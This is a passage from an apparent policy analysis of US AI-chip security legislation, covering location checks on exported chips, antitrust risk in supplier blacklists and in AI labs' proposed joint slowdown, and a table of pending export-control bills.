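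The declaration option could favour American cloud companies. They could use it if they satisfied the department that they kept secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. A Malaysian company would first have to persuade the department that it was reliable, or accept one of the other methods.

The amendment provides much less control than a lessor has. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware. It also does not cover chips in the United States. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and export controls had not solved the problem.

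Industry has disagreed about whether location checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software suggests that Foster was right about basic location checks.

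In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out a weakness in the inspections. The March text calls them "periodic", so an owner might know when to expect one and could move chips back in time. Inspections are also only one of several options the department could choose. A surprise visit combined with regular location checks would be much harder to evade than either alone.

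By early December the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to put three export-control measures into the defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to include them in the defence bill. The final text may differ from Huizenga's.

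### Agreements among suppliers

A joint refusal to sell would be easier to challenge than one supplier's policy. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so a plaintiff would not have to prove that any supplier had a monopoly.

A shared blacklist of dangerous customers would raise a similar problem. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers, refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of its members' designs, and told its members which shops did not cooperate. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful in 1941 and said it would have been unlawful even if every state had forbidden such copying, because private companies may not combine to enforce the law themselves.

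Mistakes on a shared list would also be more serious. Suppose five providers each wrongly refuse 2% of 5,000 legitimate customers. If they all follow one list, the same 100 customers will be unable to lease from any of the five, whereas hardly anyone would be refused by all five if the providers made their mistakes independently.

Yet providers have a good reason to share some information, since a customer can hide a large training run by splitting it among several of them. They could reduce the legal risk by sharing only facts, such as a false identity document, and leaving each provider to decide what to do. They could reduce it further by reporting to an agency that matched the records and warned providers, because they would then not need to see one another's customer lists or agree on whom to refuse.

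### The slowdown lawsuit and antitrust exemptions

AI developers have already faced a lawsuit over cooperation on safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

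The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than similar conduct by competitors, and four executives can support the same idea in public without promising one another anything. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, and the plaintiffs do not object to such requests. A lease-only pact among chip suppliers would be easier to attack, because customers would notice that sales had stopped and could calculate what they had lost.

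Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

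A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved and supervised by the government can cite their compliance as a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

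An exemption would be most useful for conversations that an agency cannot easily replace, such as an urgent warning that a customer has just moved a dangerous model to another cloud. It would be much harder to justify for agreements on rents, lease lengths or sales, because suppliers can monitor dangerous customers without such agreements. If Congress granted an exemption, it could require the companies to keep records of their meetings and let customers appeal, so that a competitor in Silver's position would at least learn why it had lost its supply.

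### What the pending bills would authorise

Lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports in November, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Three would put into law controls similar to those a lessor might otherwise write into its contracts.

| Bill | Authority it would create | Similar lease term |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Commerce Department could require location checks or inventories for advanced chips abroad | Named site and inspection |
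| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce Department could stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres | Approval of users |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Approval of transfers |
| MATCH Act | Pressure on allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | None |

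The defence package includes the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, but Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also targets Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

None of the four bills would give officials authority over how American customers use their chips, so a supplier would still have to decide alone whether a customer's lawful work was too dangerous.
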